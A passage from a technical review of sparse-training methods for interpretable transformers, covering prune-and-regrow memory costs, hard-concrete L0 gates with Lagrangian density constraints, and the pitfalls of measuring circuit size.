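Combining the two approaches may be more promising. After annealing, Gao and colleagues' projection may no longer let masked weights return. A prune-and-regrow phase at the final density would let some of them train for 100 steps or more before they could be pruned again. RigL's success with a network stuck on a fixed mask is a reason to try this, but there seems to be no published test on weight-sparse transformers. None of the studies discussed here measured circuit size.

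### Memory

The strongest argument for prune-and-regrow is that it saves memory. SMET stores gradients and Adam moments only for active weights, along with the positions of those weights. The next table shows how much memory the example model's weights, gradients and moments take at 32 bits per number, if every matrix is sparse and the program stores no zeros.

| Method | Stored throughout training | Needed briefly at mask updates |
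|---|---|---|
| Top-$k$ projection with dense gradients | 6.6 GB | Nothing extra |
| RigL | 0.008 GB | 0.067 GB for the gradient of one MLP matrix |
| SET or SMET | 0.008 GB | Nothing extra |

RigL needs little extra memory because it can process one matrix at a time and discard each gradient after choosing the new connections. If a matrix's full gradient doesn't fit in memory, RigL can compute it piece by piece and keep only the largest entries.

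The saving depends on what else is dense. Leaving the embedding and unembedding dense, as SMET does, would add about 0.13 GB, 16 times as much as all the sparse weights. Storing the weights as full matrices for ordinary multiplication routines would add 1.6 GB. SMET also needs a step count for each active weight. To save space, it can share counts and positions within blocks of weights that it prunes and regrows together. On a model with 1 billion parameters at a density of 0.1, blocks of 32 raised perplexity by only about one point, but such blocks would tie unrelated connections together in a circuit.

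Gao and colleagues tried discarding most of the Adam moments, but this made training noticeably worse. Prune-and-regrow can discard them because it doesn't compare masked weights with active ones at every step. It activates a candidate connection, lets it build up a gradient history, and decides at the next mask update whether to keep it. A developer who wants to save this memory therefore has to change how training selects connections as well as what it stores.

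## Learning which weights to keep with hard-concrete L0 gates

Top-$k$ projection and prune-and-regrow both select which weights to keep by a fixed rule, such as magnitude. Louizos and colleagues instead learn which weights to keep by gradient descent. The model still computes with $\theta_j=z_jw_j$, but each mask entry $z_j$ is now a random gate, resampled at every training step.

The simplest gate would be a coin toss that gives 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise. The expected number of nonzero weights is then the sum of the $\pi_j$, which is differentiable. But the prediction loss gives no useful gradient for $\pi_j$, because it depends on the result of the toss, which is 0 or 1 and doesn't change when $\pi_j$ changes slightly. Louizos and colleagues considered several ways around this. One general-purpose estimator gives very noisy gradients, and the straight-through estimator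 gives biased ones. The concrete distribution, a smooth approximation to the coin toss, gives usable gradients but never an exact zero. The hard-concrete gate can produce exact zeros because it stretches the concrete distribution slightly beyond 0 and 1 and clips the result to $[0, 1]$.

### From a uniform sample to a gate

At each training step, the program draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for every gate and computes

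$$
s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\phi}{\beta}\right),\qquad
\bar s=a+(b-a)\,s,\qquad
z=\min(1,\max(0,\bar s)),
$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function. The location $\phi$ is the only trainable number. A high location makes the gate likely to be open and a low one makes it likely to be closed. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the samples crowd towards 0 and 1, and at zero the gate becomes a coin toss. The usual constants are $\beta=2/3$, $a=-0.1$ and $b=1.1$. The table works through four samples for a gate with location 0 (all values calculated).

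| Uniform sample $u$ | $s$ | Stretched value $\bar s$ | Gate $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.964 | 1.057 | 1 |

Since $u$ doesn't depend on the location, the program can hold it fixed and differentiate the rest:

$$
\frac{\partial z}{\partial\phi}=\frac{b-a}{\beta}\,s(1-s)=1.8\,s(1-s)\quad\text{if }0<\bar s<1,
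$$

and zero if the clipping applies. In the third row, raising the location from 0 to 0.1 would raise the gate from 0.5 to about 0.545. In the first and last rows, a small change in location has no effect.

### The chance of being nonzero

The gate is zero when $s$ is at most $-a/(b-a)=1/12$. Working back through the sigmoid, this happens when $\log\frac{u}{1-u}\le-\phi-\beta\log 11$. For a uniform $u$, the probability that $\log\frac{u}{1-u}$ is below any value $x$ is $\sigma(x)$, so

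$$
p=P(z\neq0)=\sigma\!\left(\phi-\beta\log\frac{-a}{b}\right)=\sigma(\phi+1.60).
$$

Adding up these probabilities gives the expected L0. The training objective is the prediction loss plus a penalty proportional to it:

$$
\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal L(z\odot w)\big]+\lambda_0\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma(\phi_j+1.60),
$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the penalty weight. The program estimates the first term with sampled gates and computes the second exactly.

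A finished model can't keep drawing random gates. Louizos and colleagues therefore remove the noise and the temperature at test time and use

$$
\hat z=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,1.2\,\sigma(\phi)-0.1)\big).
$$

They multiply each stored weight by this value, so the final model needs no separate gates. The next table, also calculated, shows how the gate behaves at different locations.

| Location $\phi$ | Nonzero in training | Strictly between 0 and 1 in training | Gate at test time |
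|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 19% | 1 |
| 0 | 83% | 66% | 0.5 |
| −2 | 40% | 37% | 0.04 |
| −2.4 | 31% | 29% | 0 |
| −5 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0 |
| −8.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |

### Expected density and final density

Any gate with a location below about −2.4 is off in the final model, although it may have been on in up to 31 percent of training samples. The penalty therefore controls the expected density during training, which can differ from the density of the final model. For example, a matrix whose gates all had a location of −8.5 would have an expected density of 1 in 1,000 and a final density of zero.

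A more realistic case is a matrix in which 1 gate in 1,000 is wide open and the rest have a location of −8.5. Its final density is 1 in 1,000, but its expected density is twice that. A neuron with 2,048 inputs would have two permanent connections on average, plus about two more at every training step from gates that happened to open. These random connections would matter little in a model that keeps half its weights, because the permanent ones would far outnumber them. To cut them to a tenth of the permanent connections here, the closed gates would have to reach a location of −10.8.

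In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) instead use the median of each gate at test time, which replaces $\sigma(\phi)$ with $\sigma(\phi/\beta)$. A gate is then off in the final model if it is open in less than half of its training samples, which happens when $\phi$ is below −1.6. They saw no significant difference between the two rules in early tests. In their small digit-recognition networks, the medians started close together at about 0.8 and ended mostly at 0 or 1. Once most medians are at 0 or 1, the exact cutoff affects few gates.

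Neither rule guarantees an exact number of nonzero weights. If exactly $k$ are required, a developer could rank the gates by their location parameters at the end of training, keep the $k$ highest, and train the remaining weights a little longer with a fixed mask.

### Why a fixed penalty is hard to tune

A gate tends to stay open if closing it would raise the prediction loss by more than the penalty weight $\lambda_0$. The final density therefore depends on how many weights reduce the loss by more than $\lambda_0$, which nobody knows before training. That number changes as the model learns, and closing one gate changes how much other weights reduce the loss. For instance, if two weights in series carry the same signal, closing one's gate makes the other useless, so its gate closes too.

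Such chain reactions may explain an abrupt drop in density that Gallego-Posada and colleagues observed in a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. More than 80 percent of the gates stayed open as they increased the penalty weight by several orders of magnitude, but a further increase reduced the density to below 40 percent. A developer who wanted 60 percent would have had to find a penalty weight within a very narrow range.

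They also searched for the penalty weight that would give a small digit-recognition network a density of 50 percent, halving the remaining range with each trial. The first two values gave densities on either side of the target, but it still took at least six complete training runs to come within one percentage point. For a target of 0.1 percent, that tolerance would be ten times the target. Some densities may also be impossible to reach with any fixed penalty, because the loss is not convex.

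Published values of $\lambda_0$ are little help as a starting point because the same value can give penalties of very different strength. Louizos and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of training examples, while Gallego-Posada and colleagues divide it by the number of parameters.

### Replacing the penalty with a constraint

Gallego-Posada and colleagues let the developer specify the density and have the program find the price. If $\bar d(\phi)$ is the expected density, the average of all the gates' probabilities, the problem becomes

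$$
\min_{w,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal L(z\odot w)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar d(\phi)\le d_f .
$$

The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight $\mu$ that changes during training:

$$
\min_{w,\phi}\ \max_{\mu\ge0}\ \ \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal L(z\odot w)\big]+\mu\,\big(\bar d(\phi)-d_f\big).
$$

Gradient descent updates the weights and gates, and gradient ascent updates the multiplier. The derivative with respect to $\mu$ is simply the amount by which the model exceeds its target, so the ascent step is

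$$
\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \mu+\eta\,(\bar d(\phi)-d_f)\big),
$$

where $\eta$ is the multiplier's learning rate. The price starts at zero and rises for as long as the model is too dense. The extra computation is negligible, because the penalized method needs the same gradients.

With one constraint for the whole network and one gate per filter, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached expected densities of 90.4, 70.8, 50.2 and 30.3 percent for targets of 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent. With a separate constraint for each of 48 layers, the errors were at most 1.4 percentage points. Tuning 48 fixed penalties by trial and error would be impractical. For the example transformer, 50 constraints would give each matrix the same density, while a single constraint would set only the overall density and leave each matrix's density to be learned in training.

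Gallego-Posada and colleagues report that the same control works with one gate per weight in image classifiers. A target of 1 weight in 1,000 is much harder. An overshoot of 0.3 percentage points hardly matters at a target of 30 percent, but at 0.1 percent it would leave four times as many weights as intended. The multiplier also changes more slowly as the density falls. At a density of 1 percent, the model has ten times too many weights, but the ascent step is 92 times smaller than at the 83 percent where gates with location 0 start. The arithmetic suggests that constraining the logarithm of the density would suit a very sparse model better, because the step would then depend on the ratio between the current density and the target, but this is untested.

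In 2020, Wang and colleagues added a quadratic term to the Lagrangian in work on structured pruning of language models:

$$
\mu_1\,(\bar d-d_f)+\mu_2\,(\bar d-d_f)^2 .
$$

Its derivative with respect to density is $\mu_1+2\mu_2(\bar d-d_f)$. The quadratic part contributes $2\mu_2(\bar d-d_f)$, which grows in magnitude with distance from the target and changes sign when the density is too low, so it can reopen gates. With a target of 0.1 percent, though, this term can be much larger above the target than below it. Its magnitude is $1.66\,\mu_2$ at a density of 83 percent but only $0.002\,\mu_2$ at a density of zero. It would speed up the early decline in density but do little to reopen gates in a model that had closed them all.

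### One overshoot, step by step

The multiplier accumulates past gaps between the density and the target, which can carry the density well past the target. Suppose that the target is 30 percent and that a multiplier of 1 would hold the density steady. In each round the multiplier first changes by $\bar d-0.3$. The density then falls by 10 percentage points for each unit the multiplier is above 1, or rises at the same rate if the multiplier is below 1. The density starts at 90 percent, its maximum. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

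| Round | Multiplier | Density at the end of the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.20 | 88% |
| 4 | 2.28 | 67% |
| 6 | 2.86 | 32% |
| 7 | 2.89 | 13% |
| 8 | 2.72 | 0% |
| 13 | 1.22 | 0% |
| 14 | 0.92 | 1% |

By round 7 the model satisfies the constraint, but the multiplier has accumulated six rounds of large violations and is almost three times as high as it needs to be. The multiplier can fall by at most 0.3 per round, so it continues to close gates and then keeps them closed until round 14.

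Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw a milder version in a convolutional network for recognising digits, also with a target of 30 percent. Their remedy is to reset the multiplier to zero as soon as the model meets its target:

$$
\mu\leftarrow
\begin{cases}
\mu+\eta\,(\bar d-d_f) & \text{if }\bar d>d_f\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

In the example, the reset would come in round 8. With the penalty gone, only the prediction loss would act on the gates, and useful ones could reopen. The reset also has a theoretical justification, because when the density is below its target, $\bar d-d_f$ is negative and the value of $\mu$ that maximises $\mu(\bar d-d_f)$ is zero. In the reported experiments, the density rose slightly after each reset, and the multiplier soon grew again and corrected it. The final model's density can therefore be slightly above its target.

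The sketch below shows a full training step with this rule. It updates the multiplier just before the other parameters, whereas the published method updates them simultaneously. This makes little difference when the steps are small.

```
for each training step:
    draw u for every gate and compute z from u and phi
    loss = next-token loss with the weights w × z
    d    = average of sigmoid(phi + 1.60) over all gates
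    if d > target: mu = mu + eta × (d − target)
    else:          mu = 0
    update w and phi to reduce loss + mu × (d − target)
```

The target can also follow one of the density schedules described earlier. This keeps the violation small throughout training, so less of it accumulates in the multiplier.

### When all the gates close

Overshooting the target is riskier when the goal is to keep 0.1 percent of the weights than when it is to keep 30 percent, because almost any overshoot then closes nearly all the gates. Gao and colleagues tested hard-concrete gates on a toy language task and often found that training switched off all the weights and the model stopped learning, especially when the penalty was strong.

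A closed gate is hard to reopen because the clipping blocks its gradient. For one sample, the two gradients are

$$
\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w}=z\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta},\qquad
\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\phi}=w\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\theta}.
$$

If the sampled gate is zero, both are zero. At a location of −8.5, this happens in 999 steps out of 1,000, so in a run of 50,000 steps the gate would get a gradient from the prediction loss only about 50 times. Under top-$k$ projection, by contrast, a masked weight can get a gradient at every step. Even when the gate opens, $\partial\mathcal L/\partial\theta$ is zero if its weight leads into a neuron with no open outgoing gates. Louizos and colleagues recognised that clipping makes the gradients sparse, but expected no serious problem because common activation functions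 do the same. Their expectation is reasonable for gates that are open a third of the time, but less so for gates that are open once in 1,000 steps.

The penalty acts at every step. Its gradient is $\lambda_0\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the gate's chance of being open, so under plain gradient descent a gate closes more slowly as it nears zero. Taking a gate from a 50 percent chance of being open to 0.1 percent needs about nine times as many steps as taking it to 1 percent (calculated for the penalty alone). Adam removes this slowdown when $\epsilon$ is negligible, because it equalises step sizes. A gate that rarely gets a gradient from the prediction loss then keeps moving towards closure at full speed.

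Gao and colleagues made two changes, the first to the gates' starting values. Louizos and colleagues give all the gates in a layer almost the same location, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. If the locations are centered on 0, most gates start with an 83.0 to 83.3 percent chance of being open. The penalty then pushes them down together, and if the prediction loss doesn't separate them quickly, they may all close at about the same time. Gao and colleagues draw the initial values from a scaled Bernoulli distribution, which has only two possible values, with a fixed initial sparsity. If these values are the gate locations, as the context suggests, some gates start clearly more open than the rest. They don't publish the two values or the initial sparsity, so anyone who copies the method has to choose them.

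The second change is a floor on the penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty becomes

$$
\lambda_0\max\Big(\sum_j p_j,\ k_{\min}\Big).
$$

When the expected L0 falls below $k_{\min}$, the penalty becomes constant, so its gradient is zero and it no longer pushes the gates shut. This also gives some control over the final sparsity. It resembles a multiplier restart, since both turn the penalty off when the model reaches its target. With a fixed $\lambda_0$, however, the penalty returns at full strength as soon as the expected L0 rises above $k_{\min}$, while a multiplier has to build up again from zero.

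The floor applies only to the expected L0, not to the final one. If every gate drifted to −8.5, the expected density would meet a floor of 1 in 1,000, but the final model would be empty. A developer should therefore log the number of gates above −2.4 along with the expected density. Even with both changes, the gates gave a slightly higher loss than top-$k$ projection.

### Gates that barely move

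Gates can also fail by staying open. In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gale, Elsen and Hooker could not use gates to train a sparse ResNet-50 without badly damaging its accuracy. Gallego-Posada and colleagues reproduced the problem in wide residual networks, a related type of image classifier, and traced it to two settings.

The first was the learning rate of the gates. At 0.1, the same rate as for the weights, the gate medians stayed at fractional values and hardly spread out. Training could lower the penalty by making all the gates slightly less likely to open, but none reached zero, so the final network was still dense. Raising only the gates' rate to 6 separated them into open and closed gates, and the network became sparse without losing accuracy.

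The second was weight decay. Louizos and colleagues use a version that penalizes each squared weight in proportion to its gate's chance of being open:

$$
\sum_j p_j\,w_j^2 .
$$

Training can reduce this sum by shrinking the weights or by closing the gates. In a layer with a target density of 70 percent, about 60 percent of the gates closed instead of 30 percent. Gallego-Posada and colleagues fixed this by treating $p_j$ as a constant when computing the gradient of this term, so weight decay affects only the weights.

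AdamW avoids this problem because it applies decay directly to the stored weights. But if the program also applies decay to the locations, it pulls them towards 0, where a gate is open 83 percent of the time. With a decay of 0.1, the formula given earlier for hidden weights implies that a steady full-size push can't take a location below about −10. A closed gate's location could just reach −8.5, but not the −10.8 that would keep random connections rare. Exempting the locations from decay is safer.

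The large $\epsilon$ that suits top-$k$ training is also unsuitable for gates. When the constraint uses the average over all 411 million gates in the example model, its gradient for a gate at location 0 is only $3.4\times10^{-10}\,\mu$. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 would practically freeze the gates unless the multiplier became enormous, and even the default of $10^{-8}$ would slow them down until $\mu$ reached about 30. Gates therefore need their own learning rate and $\epsilon$, or a constraint on a larger scale, such as the number of nonzero weights divided by the budget. (These are calculations, and they ignore the gradient of the prediction loss.)

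The starting density matters too. Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained ResNet-50 to a target density of 70 percent, with gates that were initially open either 99 or 92 percent of the time. The 99 percent start gave a lower final error, and its advantage lasted throughout training. A sparse start limits the model before it has learned which connections it needs. This result is evidence against a very sparse Bernoulli start, but the target density wasn't low enough for collapse to be the main danger.

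### Noise and memory with a gate for every weight

Louizos and colleagues draw one set of gates per batch. All the examples in a batch pass through the same random network, so a larger batch doesn't average out the noise from the gates. In a very sparse model, a single missing connection can break a computation. If each of the 9 edges in the quote-closing circuit had a gate that was open 99 percent of the time, at least one would be closed in about 9 percent of training steps. The penalty pushes gates toward closing, but the prediction loss pushes important gates further open, so they should eventually settle well above a location of 3.

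Drawing several samples of the gates for each batch reduces the noise but multiplies the computation. When training is spread over several processors, each can instead draw its own gates for its share of the batch, which takes less computation. Louizos and colleagues did this with two processors. With eight, the variance due to the gates would be an eighth of what it is with one shared sample.

The gates take up a fixed amount of extra memory. Gallego-Posada and colleagues point out that giving every weight a gate doubles the number of trainable parameters. In the example model, the gates' location parameters, their gradients and their two Adam moments would take another 6.6 gigabytes, bringing the total to 13.2. The program also has to generate 411 million random numbers per step and either store the sampled gates for the backward pass or generate them again.

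Most uses of the method avoid these problems by sharing gates. Louizos and colleagues use one gate for all the weights leaving an input neuron. Sheared LLaMA, probably the best-known use in language models, puts gates on whole layers, attention heads and other large components to cut a large trained model down to a smaller one. The example model would need 1,024 gates for its attention heads and 65,536 for its MLP neurons, compared with 411 million for its weights. A shared gate also collects gradients from many weights, and the target fraction of such components to keep is typically far above 1 in 1,000. Success with heads and layers is therefore weak evidence that gates on single weights would work.

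### Learned masks without random gates

Gao and colleagues use learned masks to prune a trained model down to the circuit for one task. Each node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream) gets one trainable number between −1 and 1, and stays in the circuit if that number is positive. The forward pass applies this threshold, but the backward pass uses the derivative of a sigmoid because the threshold has no useful derivative. Training minimizes the task loss plus a coefficient times the number of nodes kept.

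This removes the sampling noise and the gap between training-time and test-time gates, but the penalty is still just as hard to tune. For every combination of model and task, Gao and colleagues run an automatic search over the coefficient and seven other settings, using 256 pruning runs. The early results are generally poor and the later ones much better. Since a run can still end with a number of nodes far from what the target loss requires, they then search for the exact number separately. They also tried pruning with hard-concrete gates and couldn't beat the simpler mask.

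A search like this is feasible because pruning a small model for one task takes little compute and the weights stay fixed. Repeating a pretraining run 256 times to find the right penalty is infeasible, so gates on the weights themselves would need a constraint or some other direct control of the density.

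## Comparing the methods on loss, circuit size and cost

Apparently no published experiment has trained the same transformer with all three families of method. The T5 comparison described earlier covered top-$k$ masks, gradual pruning and prune-and-regrow, but not L0 gates. Two other experiments compared gates with selection by magnitude, but both measured only how well the models predicted.

### Gates against magnitude

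Gao and colleagues trained models on a toy language task with top-$k$ projection and with hard-concrete gates, using their modified starting values and penalty for the gates. The gates gave a slightly higher loss at every sparsity level. That makes top-$k$ the safer first choice, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single plot and they don't say how many settings they tried for each method. Gates have more settings that can be chosen badly. For example, if the gates were trained with the same $\epsilon$ of 0.1 as the top-$k$ models, their values may have changed too slowly. The gates also had a penalty of fixed strength, so the test doesn't cover the Lagrange multiplier that Gallego-Posada and colleagues use to reach a chosen density.

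Gale and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2019. They trained a transformer to translate English into German for 500,000 steps per run, at sparsities from 50 to 98 percent, and made almost all its parameters sparse, including the embeddings. They compared four methods:

- gradual magnitude pruning, with the same density in every layer
- L0 gates, with one gate per weight
- variational dropout, which adds random noise to every weight, learns how much noise each one tolerates, and removes the most tolerant weights after training
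- random removal, as a baseline that any useful method should beat

The comparison set no limit on tuning and included more than 4,000 experiments, some of them on an image classifier. Gates, variational dropout and magnitude pruning all beat removing weights at random. Gates and variational dropout gave the best translations at low and medium sparsity, but magnitude pruning was best at high sparsity, overtaking variational dropout at 80 percent.

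Gao and colleagues describe their result as in line with this one. The two results agree only at high sparsity, since gates did better than magnitude pruning in the less sparse translation models. The order might be reversed at high sparsity because closed gates are hard to reopen.

The gates could also learn how many weights each layer should keep, while magnitude pruning had to remove the same fraction everywhere. In the best models at 90 percent sparsity, the gates kept more weights in the embeddings, the MLPs and the attention outputs, and fewer in the query and value matrices. Magnitude pruning still produced translations that were as good or better. This indirectly supports keeping the same fraction of weights in every layer, though the gates could have allocated weights better and lost the benefit through worse training.

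All the runs had the same number of training steps, which favoured the slower methods. The transformer with magnitude pruning trained 1.24 times as fast as the one with gates and 1.65 times as fast as the one with variational dropout. Gale and colleagues cite evidence that longer training can improve this kind of model by as much as 2 BLEU, so a comparison at equal compute would have favoured magnitude pruning even more.

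The ranking didn't hold for the image classifier ResNet-50. There, variational dropout was best at high sparsity, but it used so much memory that each run needed 32 accelerators instead of 8. Gates failed across hundreds of experiments. Each model either kept its accuracy without becoming sparse or became sparse and did little better than guessing. Gallego-Posada and colleagues later fixed a similar failure by changing two settings, so even a very large search can miss the settings a method needs.

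The sparsest translation models kept 2 percent of their weights, while the sparsest transformers that Gao and colleagues trained kept 0.1 percent. Magnitude pruning did better relative to the other methods as sparsity rose, which suggests that it would also do best at 0.1 percent. Nobody appears to have tested gates with a density constraint near that level.

### Lower loss can come with larger circuits

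Gao and colleagues plot each model's prediction loss against the size of its circuits. A lower loss alone doesn't necessarily improve a model meant to be interpretable, so a change to the training recipe is a clear gain only if it reduces loss or circuit size without increasing the other.

More training data lowers the prediction loss but generally makes the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues found no overall improvement in the combination of the two, at least around the token budgets they used. Their dataset had 35 billion tokens of Python generated by language models, 10 billion of them deliberately simple and repetitive.

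They don't explain the effect. Perhaps a model that trains for longer learns more behaviours with the same number of nonzero weights, so more of those weights have to serve several purposes.

The choice of interpretability measure matters too. A separate experiment replaced the activation of every node in a circuit with a step function with only two values. If the task loss stays low, a reader needs to know only when each node is on, not how strongly. The next table compares the reported effects on this measure and on circuit size.

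| Change | Prediction loss | Circuits | Nodes that work as on-off switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| More total weights, same number nonzero | Lower | Smaller | More often (a noisy trend) |
| More nonzero weights, same total | Lower | Larger | More often |
| More training tokens | Lower | Usually larger | Not reported |

Adding nonzero weights therefore makes a model less interpretable when measured by circuit size, but more interpretable when measured by the on-off test. Only widening the model improves the results in all three columns.

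Most of the evidence on optimizer settings, schedules and gates is about loss only. For instance, the gates' slightly higher loss doesn't show whether they would give larger or smaller circuits than top-$k$ projection at the same loss.

Measuring circuits in every experiment is difficult mainly because it takes so much computation. At 256 pruning runs per task, evaluating one model on all 20 of Gao and colleagues' tasks takes 5,120 runs. A developer could start with a few tasks and keep the search settings fixed. Extracting circuits at several points after the model reaches its final density would also help in choosing a token budget. With the usual 50 percent anneal, these points can come from anywhere in the second half of the run. The learning rate is still falling during that period, so an intermediate checkpoint will look somewhat worse than a run scheduled to end there.

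### Measuring the size of a circuit

Gao and colleagues prune a model to the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss on each task, freeze the other nodes at their averages, and count the remaining edges. The target is usually 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token. A model's score is the geometric mean of its edge counts over all 20 tasks. This keeps a few large circuits from dominating, since halving a circuit of 10 edges changes the score as much as halving one of 1,000. After choosing the nodes, they rescale and shift the pruned model's logits to lower the task loss, because pruning often leaves the model over- or underconfident. They say it is unclear whether this correction is justified in general.

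Several of these choices can change which model appears to have the smaller circuits. The most basic is whether to count nodes or edges. Suppose that in a dense model, 10 channels feed 10 neurons, which write to 10 other channels. This circuit has 30 nodes and 200 edges. If each neuron in a sparse model used only two of those inputs and two of those outputs, the circuit would have 40 edges but still 30 nodes. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but part of the reduction follows directly from removing weights.

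Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this pattern in vision transformers. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from a trained image classifier, retrained it to recover accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 image classes. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the dense model's, but slightly more nodes. The dense circuits contained 15 percent of the model's nodes on average. The pruned circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more when pruning took input activations into account, and 2.12 points more when it used magnitude alone.

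These models were trained with dense weights and pruned afterwards, and they were at least 100 times as dense as a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. The result is therefore weak evidence against training a model to be sparse. It is better evidence that edge and node counts can lead to different conclusions, and that edge counts such as the 16-fold reduction should be reported with node counts.

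Normalisation can also make circuits look too small. Deleting nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the normalisation layer then scales up what is left, so a few nodes that each had a small effect in the full model can determine the prediction. Zhang prevents this by never letting the normalisation layers divide by less than they did in the full model. Without that limit, the circuits of the dense and 70 percent sparse models reproduced their models' decisions much less accurately than those of the 90 percent sparse models. The pruned models' circuits also looked smaller.

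The results also depend on what replaces the activations of deleted nodes. Gao and colleagues tried using activations from the paired prompt, which differs only in the detail that decides the answer. This gave better scores but missed parts of the circuit. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string, and the variable has the same name in both prompts. The substitution leaves the name's activations unchanged, so pruning can discard the nodes that carry the name without penalty. The circuits performed much worse when deleted nodes were given random activations from the training data instead of averages, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by that standard.

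The target loss can change how models rank by circuit size. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* compares three groups of models that were trained on different proofs before a final stage of reinforcement learning. One group was trained on a full curriculum, another only on proofs that use a single rule, and the third only on proofs that combine rules. The curriculum group had the largest circuits with a loss limit of 0.04, but the single-rule group did with limits from 0.08 to 0.20. The result at 0.04 is the least reliable, because only 30 percent of the extracted circuits met that limit, compared with 63 percent at 0.08. Another extraction method, which selected nodes mainly by the accuracy they preserved, gave the curriculum group the smallest circuits.

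A comparison of training recipes should therefore report nodes and edges at several target losses, with the same extraction settings for every model. Gao and colleagues vary the target loss in their main comparison of sparse and dense models, and the sparse models' circuits have fewer edges at every target loss they tested.

### A replication with smaller but sometimes misleading circuits

The independent replication mentioned at the start used top-$k$ training on short stories in English and counted circuit size in nodes. All three of its sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss on two tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and choosing the pronoun for the first of two people in a sentence. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.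 Because these are node counts, the advantage can't come only from having fewer weights.

However, the replication used a more lenient test than Gao and colleagues did. It set deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value, which usually gave much smaller circuits. Its author later suggested that using averages might have produced more faithful circuits.

Several checks showed that pruning can produce a circuit that solves the task differently from the full model:

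- **A nonsense task.** The author asked for "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one attention head looked back strongly at the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and worked only because the remaining nodes responded to little except names.
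- **Changed roles.** One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned one.
- **Wrong generalisation.** The author pruned for the two-person task using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of such sentences.

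Holding the normalisation factors at their values in the full model made circuits much larger at a given loss. It improved generalisation in the wider of two models but worsened it in the narrower one.

The author says that these results count against the pruning method and have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. That is fair, because every failure occurred after training had finished. But the results also make circuit size a less reliable way to compare recipes. If pruning can find a small circuit that the model doesn't use, a recipe might score well because it makes such circuits easier to find. Developers can use the nonsense task as a control, checking whether a new recipe shrinks circuits more on real tasks than on meaningless ones.

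### Other trained models

*Circuit Claims* describes the largest independent set of weight-sparse models among these studies. Its main models have about 416 million parameters and almost the same shape as the example model. They predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It used top-$k$ masking to train three models at each of five sparsity levels. Each model was trained on 5 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy over two test sets, calculated from the published scores. "Varied formats" means that the training data presents the same kinds of proof in more ways.

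| Sparsity | Standard data | Varied formats | Most varied formats | Standard data, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 59.3% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 93.7% |
| 25% | 66.6% | 55.8% | 63.7% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% | 99.0% |
| 75% | 69.9% | 60.5% | 56.7% | 96.6% |
| 90% | 74.2% | 60.7% | 60.8% | 98.3% |

On the standard data, accuracy rose with sparsity, but the other columns show no steady trend. Removing 90 percent of the weights did no visible harm. That is not very surprising, since the task has only nine kinds of proof and the sparsest models still had about 40 million nonzero weights. All the models trained at the same constant learning rate, although Gao and colleagues' square-root rule would have made it about three times as high at 90 percent sparsity. The rule may matter less on easy tasks at mild sparsity. The study's main results pool circuit sizes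 over all five sparsity levels, so they don't show whether the sparser models had smaller circuits.

*no_topk*, a public model card from asher577, describes another model trained with Gao and colleagues' procedure. The model has two layers, a width of 3,072 and a density of 1 percent, and was trained on 1 billion tokens of short stories without activation sparsity. At that density, the average neuron has about 31 incoming connections, far more than at the density where neurons start to lose all of them. The card includes no loss or circuit results.

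Despite its title, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trains small story models in which all the weights are dense. Only a few MLP neurons are active for each token. In the main model, this is 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer. The researchers extracted circuits for 15 prompts beyond their main example. Fourteen of these reached at least 95 percent of the full model's probability for the chosen token with no more than 50 neurons, and the median circuit had 12.

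Gao and colleagues' quote-closing circuit also has 12 nodes, but the two counts are hardly comparable. Korznikov and colleagues count only MLP neurons, leave attention intact, and explain one prompt at a time. Each of their neurons has 256 incoming and 256 outgoing weights, so 12 neurons have 6,144 weights, compared with 9 edges in the quote-closing circuit. Sparse activations can therefore give circuits that have few neurons but many connections.

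### Judging single weights

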